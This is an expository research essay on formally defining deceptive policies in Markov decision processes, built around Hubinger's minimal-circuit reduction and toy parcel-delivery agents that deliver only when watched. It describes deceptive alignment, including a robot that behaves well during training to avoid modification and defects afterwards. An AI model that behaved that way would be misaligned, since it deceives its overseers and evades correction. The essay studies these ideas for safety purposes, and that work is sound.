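# Formal Definitions of Deceptive Policies in Markov Decision Processes and Their Use in Safety Arguments

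## The question and the background it needs

A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation an agent can meet. AI safety researchers loosely call a policy deceptive when the agent behaves well where someone checks or rewards good behaviour and differently elsewhere. A formal definition replaces this description with a yes-or-no test on policies in a mathematical model of a task, usually a Markov decision process. Such a test is harder to write than it looks. A short question from 2018 about very small programs shows why researchers want one.

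Paul Christiano (2018), in *Open question*, asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit (a network of elementary logical operations) that solves a problem can be a "daemon". He uses the word to mean a program that has its own goals and performs well because doing so happens to serve them. For example, someone might search for an algorithm that predicted well in the past and rely on it for future predictions. The search may turn up an algorithm that predicts well only because it has worked out that good predictors survive. When conditions change, that algorithm may give answers that advance its own goals against the user's interests.

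Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit could not be a daemon. A daemon has to use some computation to decide whether to perform well. On the problem at hand it always decides to, so a smaller circuit could have that decision built in and omit the reasoning, and it could never decide otherwise. Shah (2018), in *The Alignment Newsletter #6*, restated the point in terms of speed, saying that a program that works out whether to be honest or to mislead is slower than one that omits the step. Christiano also gave a second argument for the same intuition, which is that the part of the daemon that solves the problem is itself a smaller circuit.

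Neither version is a proof, and Christiano named two obstacles to making one. The first, which he called the most serious, was that nobody had clearly defined what a proof should rule out, because "daemon", "optimization" and "generic problem" were all informal terms. The second was that the parts of a computation can be hard to separate, in the extreme case because of cryptographic obfuscation. No efficient procedure could then extract the smaller circuit from the daemon, even if the smaller circuit exists.

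Readers tried to supply the missing definition but immediately ran into difficulties. One commenter under the post suggested that a circuit contains a daemon if it does more optimization than the problem requires, then gave a counterexample. Suppose the task is to predict, to some accuracy, a powerful agent whose behaviour includes random errors. The smallest adequate circuit will reproduce the agent without the errors, because memorising them would take extra gates, and so will pursue the agent's goals more effectively than the task required. Another commenter described a circuit that takes the description of any computer program and outputs the first steps of its run. Given a program that simulates a scheming person, even the smallest such circuit simulates a schemer. The question is therefore trivial unless it excludes problems that already contain agents. The word "generic" was meant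 to exclude them, but it was also undefined.

Christiano narrowed the claim in the same discussion by distinguishing two kinds of daemon. An upstream daemon aims at something that tends to cause good performance. For example, a delivery robot that wants an empty van will deliver its parcels, but may tip them into a river if the river is closer. A downstream daemon aims at something that good performance helps it get, such as its own survival, and reasons backwards to the conclusion that it should perform well. His argument for "no" plausibly applies only to downstream daemons, because only they reason about whether to perform well, and a smaller circuit could skip that reasoning.

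### The model of a task

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a task in which an agent acts step by step and its actions can affect what comes next. It has five parts, T = (X, A, p, P, r). Suppose an agent handles two parcels, one after the other, and a supervisor sometimes watches.

- X is the set of states. Here there are two, "watched" and "unwatched".
- A is the set of actions: "deliver" and "keep".
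- p is the distribution over start states. The agent starts out watched with probability 0.9.
- P gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action. In this example the second parcel also comes up watched with probability 0.9, whatever the agent did with the first.
- r is the reward for each action in each state: 1 for delivering and 0 for keeping, watched or not.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Definitions of a Markov decision process vary a little. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), for instance, lists four parts and leaves out the start distribution.

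A policy, π, gives an action for each state, or a probability for each action. The value of a policy, V(π), is the total reward it can expect to collect:

V(π) = E[ r(a₀ | x₀) + r(a₁ | x₁) + … ]

The average runs over start states, over the chances in P and over any randomness in the policy. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines value in this way from a fixed start state, and p then averages over the starts. For tasks without an end, authors commonly multiply each later reward by a further factor between 0 and 1 so that the sum stays finite. The parcel task has four policies that do not randomise:

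| Policy | When watched | When unwatched | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always deliver | deliver | deliver | 2.0 |
| Deliver only when watched | deliver | keep | 1.8 |
| Deliver only when unwatched | keep | deliver | 0.2 |
| Never deliver | keep | keep | 0 |

Accepting every policy with a value of at least 1.8 means accepting the agent that keeps parcels when the supervisor isn't watching. If the supervisor watched the agent throughout testing, the first two policies would both score 2, so their scores could not tell them apart. A definition of deception therefore has to be based on something other than value.

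The model so far assumes that the agent sees the true state. Murphy treats this as a simplification of a more general case, the partially observable MDP, in which the agent receives only observations that depend on a hidden state. The parcel agent might see a camera's light without knowing whether anyone is at the monitor. Its policy must then depend on the light, and perhaps on its memory of earlier lights. A human evaluator can also have incomplete information. A supervisor who has records only of the watched parcels cannot use them to distinguish an agent that always delivers from one that delivers only when watched.

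### Predicates, circuits and reductions

A predicate is a test that returns yes or no, such as "is even" for whole numbers. For the parcel task, a predicate on a policy and a state could return yes when the state is unwatched and the policy keeps the parcel there. The policy as a whole would fail if the predicate returned yes in at least one state. Evan Hubinger's 2019 argument about minimal circuits uses a predicate of this form, C(π, x), without specifying its content. The parcel predicate is a poor test of deception because an agent that never delivers also fails it, even though that agent hides nothing. Adding the condition that the policy delivers when watched would fix this. Applying the amended predicate to one state requires checking the policy's behaviour in another, which is possible because the whole policy is an input.

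Boolean circuits give "smallest" a precise meaning. A circuit passes input bits through gates such as AND, OR and NOT, without loops, and outputs bits. Its size is the number of gates. For example, the function that returns 1 when exactly one of two bits x and y is 1 can be computed with five gates, as (x AND NOT y) OR (y AND NOT x), or with four, as (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y). A minimal circuit for a task is one with the fewest gates among those that reach a given score.

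The parcel policies can be built as circuits whose input bit is 1 when the agent is watched and whose output bit is 1 when it delivers. "Deliver only when watched" needs no gates, only a wire from input to output. "Always deliver" takes two gates, as x OR NOT x, unless the rules provide a constant 1 that doesn't count as a gate. Without such a constant, the smallest circuit that reaches a required value of 1.8 is the wire, which makes the agent keep every parcel when it is unwatched. Raising the required value to 2 rules out the wire. This toy case does not answer Christiano's question about daemons, since a wire has no goals and does no reasoning, but it does separate that question from the question of how the smallest circuit behaves.

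A reduction turns any instance of one problem into an instance of another, so that an answer to the second settles the first. For example, multiplication reduces to squaring because xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²) / 2, so a machine that can square, add, subtract and halve can also multiply. A reduction can also show that the second problem is unsolvable if the first is. If a machine could add, subtract and halve but not multiply, it could not square either. Hubinger's argument uses a reduction in this second way, from the safety of minimal circuits to the safety of the searches that such circuits may run.

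### Preferences for short programs and for fast ones

Many programs can reach the same score, so any method of choosing one needs another criterion. A simplicity prior favors programs with short descriptions, and a speed prior favors programs that compute little. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives an example where the two priors favor different programs. The task is to output a path through one long and complicated maze. A program that lists every turn is long but runs quickly, while a general procedure for searching mazes is short but has to search each time it runs. A simplicity prior may pick the search procedure even though training never involves a second maze.

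Christiano's suspicion concerned only speed. He was fairly convinced that daemons are a real problem for Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that gives more weight to shorter programs and puts no limit on how long they run. He attributed the problem to too much computing power. He used circuit size as a proxy for the amount of computation, since each gate in a loop-free circuit operates once per input. He conceded that the question mattered little in practice, because almost all realistic learning methods are strongly biased towards simplicity, but it was useful as an easier case for developing concepts. Hubinger and colleagues took up his guess as a "speculative conjecture" that no circuit of minimal size or minimal depth (the longest chain of gates from input to output) that solves a problem runs a search of its own. Their conjecture is broader than his question, since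 a program can search without being a daemon.

### Deceptive alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization* supplied a more careful vocabulary for what Christiano had called a daemon. It defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Training is one such search, and the model it produces is sometimes also an optimizer, with an objective that may differ from the training objective. Such a model is pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the training objective on past data but not robustly elsewhere. It is deceptively aligned if it also has enough information about the training objective to seem fitter for selection than it is. A deceptively aligned model does what training rewards in order to protect a different goal.

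The paper's worked example is a robot on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. There are five episodes, and the trainers can modify the robot only after the first two. If it goes to B during training, they change it so that it seeks A from then on, and it will have reached B once. If it goes to A twice, it escapes modification and can go to B in the remaining three episodes. A robot that knows all this therefore goes to A during training and to B afterwards, because three visits to B are better than one.

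Hubinger and colleagues propose three necessary conditions for deceptive alignment. The model's objective must extend across training updates, since otherwise the effects of those updates would not matter to that objective. The model must also represent that training selects for some objective, and at least roughly which one. Finally, it must predict that the threat of modification will end, since otherwise waiting would not advance its objective. The model need not be able to tell when training has ended. If the robot could not tell one episode from another, its best policy would be to head for B with some intermediate probability in every episode.

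All three conditions concern what a model aims at and what it represents, so deceptive alignment is a claim about a model's reasons, whereas a predicate over an MDP describes behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues stress that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure and cannot be determined from its inputs and outputs. The wire in the parcel task and a scheming agent that delivers under observation to avoid retraining take the same action in every state. They are therefore the same policy, and every predicate on policies and states has the same value for both. A behavioural test can also miss deceptive alignment. If a deceptively aligned model never has a chance to defect within the states of X, it behaves there exactly as an honest one would and passes any behavioural test confined to X.

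A prior that penalises computation should count against a deceptively aligned model, because the model has to watch for opportunities to defect as well as do the task. Hubinger and colleagues add that on complex tasks this extra computation may be small compared with what the task itself requires. A prior that prefers short descriptions may favour the model, because it can pick up details of the training objective from its surroundings while it runs and need not store them all internally.

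### What a definition is for

A definition of deceptive policies can be used to argue that some learner, or some rule for choosing programs, may produce one. The argument needs only one task and one state in which the chosen policy meets the definition. But if the definition is so broad that it covers the wire, or any policy that errs when unwatched, the conclusion may be true and still give little cause for alarm.

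A definition can also be used to argue that a given policy is not deceptive. The policy must then pass the test at every state, including untested ones. The danger is that the test is too narrow and misses the conduct people were worried about. Christiano remarked that it is often right to define things so that one can prove the theorem. That is sound advice for someone exploring a problem, but a guarantee obtained this way protects against deception only as far as the definition captures it.

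A behavioural definition has a practical advantage for the second use. Hubinger and colleagues observed in 2019 that algorithms for formally verifying trained models mostly checked relations between inputs and outputs, and that nobody could readily apply them to inner search because optimization had no formal specification. A predicate over policies and states is already a statement about inputs and outputs, so a verifier can use it even if nobody knows what the model is optimizing for, provided that someone has first written down which behaviour counts as deceptive.

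## Deceptiveness as a test on a policy and a state

Evan Hubinger proposed a general form for such a test in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), his answer to Christiano's question. He considers a task T = (X, A, p, P, r) and policies that choose one definite action in each state. The test is a predicate with two inputs, a policy and a state:

C : (X → A) × X → {true, false}

C(π, x) is true when policy π behaves deceptively at state x. A policy is deceptive in the task if it does so at any state at all:

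C(π) is true if and only if C(π, x) is true for some x in X

Hubinger does not specify which behaviour makes C true. A commenter under his post pointed out that his proof about minimal circuits uses no property of C, so any predicate on policies and states could replace it. The definition fixes only what information the test receives and how its results at single states combine into a result for the policy, but both choices have consequences even while C is unspecified.

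### The delivery example

A shorter version of the parcel task, with only one parcel, shows what C must do. The agent starts in the watched state with probability 0.99 and in the unwatched state with probability 0.01. It then delivers or keeps the parcel, and the task ends. Delivering earns 1 and keeping earns 0 in both states. Policy H always delivers, and policy D delivers only when watched.

V(H) = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1 = 1

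V(D) = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

A developer who accepts any policy with a value of at least 0.95 accepts both. Requiring more than 0.99 would exclude D, but also some honest agents. For example, an honest agent that fumbles one parcel in fifty, regardless of who is watching, has a value of 0.98. This is lower than D's value, so any minimum value that admits this agent also admits D.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proved a general result of this kind. They compare the true goal with a proxy goal that calls for the same behaviour in most training situations. In a few "distinguishing" situations, a policy that is perfect for the proxy can do badly on the true goal. Let α be the probability of a distinguishing situation in training, and suppose training may stop at any policy within ε of the best possible score,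 on a scale from 0 to 1. If α is no greater than ε, the acceptable policies include one that pursues the proxy perfectly after training and falls well short on the true goal. For the parcels, the proxy goal is "deliver when watched, keep otherwise", α is 0.01 and ε is 0.05. If half of all deliveries after training are unwatched, D's value drops to 0.5. The theorem does not establish whether training would find such a policy.

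As in the two-parcel task, the two policies score the same if training contains no unwatched states. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) contains a theorem about this limiting case. The theorem assumes that an evaluator observes behaviour in a finite set of situations and that policies can respond to signs of evaluation. If two policies behave identically in that set but differently outside it, no behavioural test within the set can tell them apart. This follows almost immediately from the assumptions, and the paper presents it as a conditional limit on evaluation, not a universal impossibility.

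C does not have this limit because it takes the policy itself as input, not a record of what the policy did. The policy includes an action for the unwatched state even if nobody ever observed the agent there, so C can be true of D and false of H even when all their records are identical. But an evaluator who has only the records cannot compute C, so defining it does not provide a way to detect deception from them.

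*Absent Supervisor*, a test environment in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), is a similar example. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and an agent that steps on a certain tile loses 30 points only if the supervisor is there. The agent should behave the same way in both cases. The paper compares the problem to the diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reuses the environment for agents built on language models and also treats consistent behaviour as the standard of safety. In the gridworld, the tile lies on a shorter path, so an agent gains by crossing it when the supervisor is away, whereas D gains nothing by keeping the parcel. D's score is slightly lower than H's, and D is allowed only because its score still meets the required value.

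### Why the whole policy is an input

A test that examines one action in one state, like a list of forbidden actions, cannot single out D. Let N be the agent that never delivers, which performs badly but hides nothing. If such a test passes both H and N, it must allow delivering and keeping in both states, so it also passes D. D's actions are suspicious only in combination, so a test needs the whole policy to detect them.

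The amended parcel predicate singles out D. It is true at an unwatched state if the policy keeps the parcel there but delivers it when watched, so H and N pass. A consistency test would give the same results for all three policies, but it would also fail an agent that delivers only when unwatched, even though that agent behaves worse when the supervisor is watching.

C takes a state as well as the whole policy so that its result shows where the policy is deceptive. With a result for each state, a developer can ask how often the agent will be in the states where the result is "true", or whether it can reach them at all.

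The inputs also omit the person who is deceived and the agent's beliefs and goals, though one might expect a definition of deception to include them. In the parcel task, only the labels "watched" and "unwatched" represent the supervisor, and someone has to build the meaning of those labels into C.

### Malign failure, deceptive alignment and lying

Hubinger begins his post with deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in order to be selected. He then widens the target to deceptive behaviour in general, where a model "generalizes pathologically such that it produces a malign failure". The word "malign" comes from Christiano's distinction between benign and malign failures, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues summarise. An agent fails benignly when it does not cope with a new situation, and malignly when it remains capable but uses its capability for an unintended objective. For example,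 a delivery robot fails benignly if it stalls in an unfamiliar street, and malignly if it navigates the street perfectly but takes the parcel to a hiding place.

This description is hard to turn into a predicate. "Generalizes" requires a division between training situations and new ones, but an MDP has a single set of states, so whoever defines C must add the division. "Malign" requires a way to tell misconduct by a capable agent from inability. D's one bad action could be either, because an agent whose sensor fails when the supervisor's light is off would also keep the parcel.

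The description also covers more than deceptive alignment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the example of a mouse that learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. The mouse may learn to go to the corner, and will then run there efficiently when the cheese is somewhere else. This is a malign failure, so a predicate that follows Hubinger's description could be true of the mouse even if it doesn't know that anyone is training it or expect the training to end.

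C misses a deceptively aligned model if X contains no state in which the model would defect. Hubinger and colleagues describe a stage of "pure deception", in which a model stops pursuing its own objective in the short term and cooperates fully with the selection process. The objective then has almost no influence on the model's outputs, so training puts little pressure on it to change, and it may become fixed.

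Research on language models now separates deceptive behaviour from the mechanism that produces it. The glossary in *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) defines deception by its effect, as output that systematically creates or maintains false beliefs, and has a separate entry for deceptive alignment. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) distinguishes two questions, whether a system can produce deceptive outcomes and whether deception explains why the model selected its behaviour. Old poker programs, for example, could cost gamblers money without having any deceptive intention. C addresses the first question, and it applies regardless of how a policy arose. As *AI Deception* (2025) explains, some researchers deliberately train agents to deceive, whereas in deceptive alignment deception emerges without anyone rewarding it.

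Deceptive behaviour in this sense also differs from telling a falsehood. On the most common definition of lying, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a liar makes a statement that he or she believes to be false, and nobody can lie by omitting to say something. D makes no statements, so it cannot lie, even if the supervisor concludes from the watched deliveries that every parcel arrives. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) notes that an agent can deceive through any action, including a true statement or a strategic omission. A model that learned a wrong fact and gives everyone the same wrong answer produces falsehoods, but the parcel predicate would not apply to it because it does not behave differently under observation. For C to cover false statements, the actions would have to include statements, and the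 states would have to include whatever makes those statements true or false.

### Any state, a likely state or a reachable state

Under Hubinger's definition, one deceptive state is enough to make a policy deceptive, and the condition includes neither the start distribution p nor the transition probabilities P. D is therefore deceptive whether the agent is unwatched one time in a hundred, one time in a billion or never.

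Christiano had used a similarly strict standard in *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), which defines a catastrophe as an event that developers will not accept even once. He assumed that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. A commenter objected that this cannot be true if the judge looks only at outcomes and the environment can do anything, because the environment could produce the bad outcome regardless of the agent. The same objection applies to C, so a policy can pass at every state only if C depends on what the policy does there, not just on whether the state is bad.

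A standard can be strict about deception but tolerant about performance. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), Hubinger adopts a two-part standard from Christiano. A model should always behave acceptably, and it should earn a high reward on average. Hubinger suggests that acceptable behavior might require non-deception, among other things. Honest mistakes count as acceptable, and so does doing nothing of interest. If the parcel predicate is the test of acceptability, H and the agent that fumbles one parcel in fifty meet both parts, while N meets only the first and D only the second. Christiano's standard also requires that always behaving acceptably not make a hard problem much harder.

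Whether "always" is the right requirement depends on how much harm a single failure can do. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes low-stakes settings, where no single action is catastrophic and the aim is good average performance, from high-stakes ones, where developers must avoid the worst failures. Another reason for a strict standard is that an adversary may be searching for the exceptions. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* gives the example of ten people who check an unaligned AI's proposed actions for hidden traps. The AI will probably find a harmful action that they miss, even if such actions are rare among all possible ones.

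The strict version can be true of a policy even if nobody can name the deceptive state. Hubinger discusses Christiano's example of a model that behaves badly only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody is known to have factored. If X contains all strings of text up to a sufficient length, some of them contain the factors, because the number is not prime. The model therefore meets the definition, but a tester would have to factor the number to demonstrate this. Hubinger also considers a model that waits for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an open mathematical problem. Nobody knows whether such a proof exists, so nobody knows whether C(π) is true for this model.

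One alternative is to call a policy deceptive only if its deceptive states are sufficiently probable:

Pr[C(π, x)] > δ, where x is drawn from a given distribution and δ is a threshold

For D in the delivery example, this probability is 0.01, so D is deceptive with δ = 0.001 but not with δ = 0.05. The second threshold is useless here because the test would never reject a policy that meets the required score. An agent loses 1 whenever it keeps a parcel, so a policy with a value of at least 0.95 can be in deceptive states at most 5 per cent of the time. A commenter under *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* describes a familiar standard of this type, in which engineers measure how quickly a service responds to all but a small percentage of requests.

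A small probability per parcel can also become a large one over time. If D handles 100 parcels under the same conditions, the chance that it keeps at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Hubinger works out how much testing would be needed to rule out such an event when the rate is unknown. He starts with every rate of acceptable behaviour equally likely, assumes that tests and uses are independent draws from the same distribution, and supposes that the model behaves acceptably in n tests. The probability of at least one unacceptable act in m later uses is then

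m / (m + n + 1)

After 10,000 clean tests, this estimate is about 1 per cent for the next 100 uses and about 50 per cent for the next 10,000. It is not valid for D if the supervisor watches every test, because the tests and the uses then come from different distributions. Hubinger adds that a deceptive model might defect more often on the inputs that matter most to it. The one parcel in a hundred that D keeps could be the most valuable, and the probability alone would not show this.

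Another alternative applies the strict rule only to reachable states, which are those the agent has a non-zero probability of starting in or getting to. D is deceptive on this version too, since it starts unwatched with probability 0.01. It would still be deceptive if that probability were one in a billion, but not if it were zero. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) relies on a similar fact, that whether an agent is certain to reach a given state depends on which transitions are possible and not on their exact probabilities. A developer can therefore apply the reachable-state test without knowing how often the supervisor looks away, whereas the probability test requires a value for that frequency.

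The table shows the result for D under each version when the agent is unwatched 0, 1 or 50 per cent of the time.

| D is deceptive if C(D, x) is true … | Never unwatched | Unwatched 1% of the time | Unwatched 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| for some state in X | yes | yes | yes |
| with probability above 0.001 | no | yes | yes |
| with probability above 0.05 | no | no | yes |
| for some reachable state | no | yes | yes |

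H is non-deceptive in every case. In tasks with more than one step, an agent's actions can affect which states it meets, so both alternatives also need to specify what "reachable" means. *AI Safety Gridworlds* mentions a variant in which the agent can block the supervisor's view. Suppose blocking the view is the only way to become unwatched, and a policy never blocks it but would keep a parcel if unwatched. This policy is deceptive if "reachable" means reachable by some policy, but not if it means reachable by the policy under test.

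A worst-case standard also need not use C. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure a policy's regret in each situation, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible policy there, and propose training that minimises the largest regret. They prove that any policy within ε of the minimum is within ε of the best score under every distribution of the situations considered. D's regret when unwatched is 1, so D fails this standard for any ε below 1, however rare unwatched parcels are. N fails for the same reason, since regret measures bad performance, not deception. In the grid-world experiments, training methods based on regret misgeneralised less than standard training, though they did not always find a policy that minimises the largest regret.

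The theorem assumes that developers can train in the distinguishing situations and have a reliable reward signal there. In the parcel example, those are the unwatched states, where the supervisor cannot see what to reward. The reachable-state test has a similar weakness, because D will pass if a developer computes reachability from a training task without unwatched states, even if the agent later works alone. The probabilities have to describe the conditions of use. When nobody knows them, the cautious choice is to count every state in X, although a policy may then fail because of its behaviour in states that will never occur. Christiano's rule for catastrophes is a compromise. It counts a bad decision only if the observations were plausible enough that one could fairly expect the agent to handle them. The rule needs no exact probabilities, but someone has to judge what is plausible.

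## The minimal-circuit reduction, step by step

Hubinger's answer to Christiano's question is conditional. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* assumes that the smallest adequate circuit for some set of natural tasks does machine learning, meaning that it looks for a good policy and then runs it. It also assumes that the policy this circuit finds for one of those tasks is deceptive. It concludes from these assumptions that there is a single natural task whose minimal circuit is also deceptive.

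Christiano had argued that a smaller circuit could leave out a daemon's reasoning about whether to perform well. But a circuit that runs a search may contain no such reasoning, because the reasoning is part of a policy that the search finds when it runs on particular data. Minimality limits the size of the whole circuit, including the search, but it does not make the search select small policies. Hubinger makes this point in terms of speed, saying that the fastest search algorithm does not produce the fastest model.

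### The hypotheses

Take a finite set of n tasks. A subscript shows which task something belongs to, so X_T is the state set of task T and V_T(π) is the value of policy π on it. The theorem has three hypotheses:

- π_learn is the minimal circuit whose average value over the n tasks is at least some number B.
- π_learn works by searching for a policy that does well on the task at hand and then running that policy.
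- On one of the tasks, T_bad, the policy that π_learn finds and runs is deceptive.

One circuit has to handle all the tasks, so its input must specify the task. Hubinger's example of a task is "classify this image according to this training data". For this task, a state is an image and a set of labelled examples. The circuit trains a model on the examples, applies it to the image and outputs the answer.

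The aim is to get from these n tasks to a single task whose minimal circuit is deceptive. T_bad may not be that task, because π_learn is minimal for the whole set, and a much smaller circuit without any search might do well on T_bad alone.

### The combined task

The solution is to merge the n tasks into one task, T*, which starts by picking one of them at random. It has the following parts:

- **States.** X* is the disjoint union of the tasks' state sets. This means that each state carries a label for its task, so "watched" in one task and "watched" in another are two different states.
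- **Actions.** Each state keeps the action set of the task it came from. This departs slightly from the definition of an MDP with a single set A, but standard formulations allow every state its own set of feasible actions, as *Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets* (2018) notes.
- **Start distribution.** If x is a state of task T, then p*(x) = p_T(x) / n. The probabilities within each task add up to 1/n, so over all n tasks they add up to 1.
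- **Transitions.** Within a task they stay as they were. Between states of different tasks the probability is 0.
- **Rewards.** r*(a | x) = r_T(a | x), so every action earns what it earned before.
- **Required value.** B* = B.

An agent in T* therefore starts in each of the original tasks with probability 1/n and stays in that task until the end.

### The proof

Let π be any policy on the combined states, and let V(π | x) be its expected reward starting from state x. The sums below replace the integrals in Hubinger's version, which makes no difference when the state sets are finite.

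(1) V_T*(π) = Σ p*(x) V_T*(π | x), summed over all x in X*

(2) = Σ_T Σ (1/n) p_T(x) V_T*(π | x), with the inner sum over x in X_T

(3) = Σ_T Σ (1/n) p_T(x) V_T(π | x)

(4) = (1/n) Σ_T V_T(π)

Line 1 is the definition of value as an average over start states. Line 2 groups the states by task and substitutes the definition of p*. Line 3 replaces the value from x in the combined task with the value from x in its original task. These values are equal because the agent can never leave the original task, so its rewards and transition probabilities are the same in both at every step. Line 4 factors out 1/n, leaving the value of π on task T as the inner sum.

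The value of a policy on T* is therefore its average value on the n tasks. Since B* = B, a circuit reaches the required value on T* exactly when its average value on the n tasks is at least B. The smallest circuit that meets this condition is π_learn, so π_learn is the minimal circuit for T*.

It remains to apply the deception predicate:

C(π_learn) is true in T*

if and only if C(π_learn, x) is true for some x in X*

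if and only if C(π_learn, x) is true for some task T and some x in X_T

The last line holds because T_bad contains such a state. The minimal circuit for T* is therefore deceptive, which completes the proof.

The construction works because value already averages over start states, and T* uses that average to carry out the average over tasks as well.

### Three delivery rounds

In a small example, an agent has one parcel to deliver on the north, east or south round. The agent earns a reward of 1 for delivering the parcel and 0 for keeping it. The supervisor always watches on the north and east rounds but is absent 30 per cent of the time on the south round. The circuit has three input bits. One bit is 1 when the supervisor is watching, and the other two encode the round, as 01 for north, 10 for east and 11 for south.

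The wire connects the "watched" bit to the output, so the agent delivers only when watched. Its values on the three rounds are 1, 1 and 0.7.

| Start state | Probability in its own task | Probability in T* | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, watched | 1 | 1/3 | deliver | 1 |
| East, watched | 1 | 1/3 | deliver | 1 |
| South, watched | 0.7 | 0.7/3 | deliver | 1 |
| South, unwatched | 0.3 | 0.1 | keep | 0 |

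The average over the tasks is (1 + 1 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.9. The value computed directly on T* is 1/3 + 1/3 + 0.7/3, which is also 0.9.

Now let B be 0.9. The wire has no gates, so no circuit is smaller. The only other circuits without gates are wires from the two bits that encode the round. Each of those delivers on at most two rounds, so its average is at most 2/3, which is below 0.9. The wire is therefore the minimal circuit, both for the set of tasks and for T*. The parcel predicate, which compares an unwatched state with the watched state of the same round, is true of the wire at "south, unwatched".

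The average hides the weak task. A developer who sees only the figure 0.9 cannot tell whether the agent scores 0.9 on every round or does perfectly on two rounds and badly on the third. If every value lies between 0 and 1, an average of B over n tasks lets the value on one task fall as low as

1 − n(1 − B)

or to 0, if that expression is negative. With three tasks and B = 0.9, the limit is 0.7, which is exactly the wire's value on the south round. With ten tasks the limit is 0, so an agent could fail one task completely. The more tasks a set contains, the less an average reveals about any one of them.

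Requiring at least 0.9 on each round separately would reject the wire here, but would accept it if the supervisor were absent on only 5 per cent of south rounds. The theorem requires only that C be true somewhere on T_bad, which need not be a task with a low value.

As in the two-parcel task, a higher required value rules out the wire. If B is above 0.9, the minimal circuit has one gate and is honest. One such circuit is "watched OR first round bit", which delivers in all four states because the first round bit is 1 on the south round. A lower reward for keeping an unwatched parcel can also rule out the wire. If that reward were −1, the wire would score 0.4 on the south round and 0.8 on average, which is too low for B = 0.9. The proof works for any rewards and any B, but both affect whether its hypotheses hold in a given case.

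### What the theorem establishes

The theorem proves that, if certain other things exist, some task has a deceptive minimal circuit. It does not show that minimal circuits are deceptive on most tasks or on any particular task a developer might care about, or that π_learn itself reasons about whether to perform well. Hubinger remarks that, in a sense, the circuit does its best to find and run a policy that solves the problem. It is unsafe because the easiest policy to find on some input may be deceptive.

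By the theorem's contrapositive, a positive answer to Christiano's question would require a guarantee that the searches run by minimal circuits are also safe. Suppose someone proved that the minimal circuit for a single task is never deceptive. T* is a single task, so its minimal circuit would be honest in every state, including all the states of every task that went into it. Any search a minimal circuit ran would then have to find honest policies on all of those tasks.

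### How much of the argument is about deception or search

A commenter on *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* pointed out that the proof treats C as a black box, and drew two further conclusions. One is that the proof never uses the assumption that π_learn performs a search. It needs only a circuit that is minimal for an average over a set of tasks and deceptive on one of them. The delivery rounds confirm this, since a wire performs no search and every step of the proof still applies to it.

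The other conclusion is that the theorem can become an equivalence between two statements:

- There is a set of tasks, and a required average, for which the minimal circuit is deceptive on at least one task.
- There is a single task, and a required value, for which the minimal circuit is deceptive.

The construction of T* shows that the first statement implies the second. The converse is trivial, because a single task is a set with one member. The two open questions therefore have the same answer, and the commenter asked which other questions about minimal circuits might be equivalent to them.

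Hubinger agreed that the proof could be made much more general and that this was worth exploring, but said it rests on assumptions he would trust much less in other settings. The details about search are there to give "a plausible story" for why a circuit like π_learn and a task like T_bad should exist.

The two positions are compatible, since the commenter was describing the logic and Hubinger the evidence for the hypotheses. But the equivalence shows how much depends on that evidence. If the set may have only one member, the hypothesis that its minimal circuit is deceptive somewhere is the same as the conclusion. The theorem helps only if it is easier to show that the minimal circuit is deceptive for a large set of tasks than for a single task. Search is the reason to expect this, because a circuit that runs one learning procedure may be smaller than one that contains a separate solution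 for every task. The proof leaves open whether minimal circuits would search and whether they would find deceptive policies.

The proof also works for other predicates C, so it establishes little about deception specifically. For example, let C(π, x) mean "π behaves honestly at x". The same steps then prove that if the minimal circuit for a set of tasks is honest in at least one state of one task, some single task has a minimal circuit that is honest in at least one state. The construction carries behaviour over from the set to the combined task, whatever that behaviour is.

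### Natural tasks

The informal theorem is about "natural" tasks, but nothing in the formal argument corresponds to that word. Like "generic" in *Open question*, the word is needed because the conclusion is too easy to reach without it. For the parcel predicate, the delivery rounds already provide a task whose minimal circuit is deceptive, and nobody would take this as evidence about advanced AI.

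The formal argument shows that T* exists, but concluding that T* is natural also requires assuming that a random mixture of natural tasks is natural. Hubinger defends something close to this assumption in his conclusion, where he writes that the counterexample requires only an environment diverse enough to include some learning to learn, as many realistic environments could. The assumption seems reasonable for a system that handles many kinds of request, one at a time, but it is less obvious for a mixture assembled specifically to include T_bad.

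### Ties between minimal circuits

Hubinger writes that the minimal circuit for T* equals π_learn because both are the smallest circuit that meets the same condition. This assumes that the smallest circuit is unique. If any circuit meets the condition, there is a smallest size, since sizes are whole numbers, but several circuits may have that size.

Some ties are harmless because the tied circuits compute the same function. For example, the two circuits given earlier for "exactly one of x and y is 1" both have three gates if NOT gates are ignored, as they sometimes are in research on circuit size. The two circuits are identical as policies, so C cannot distinguish them.

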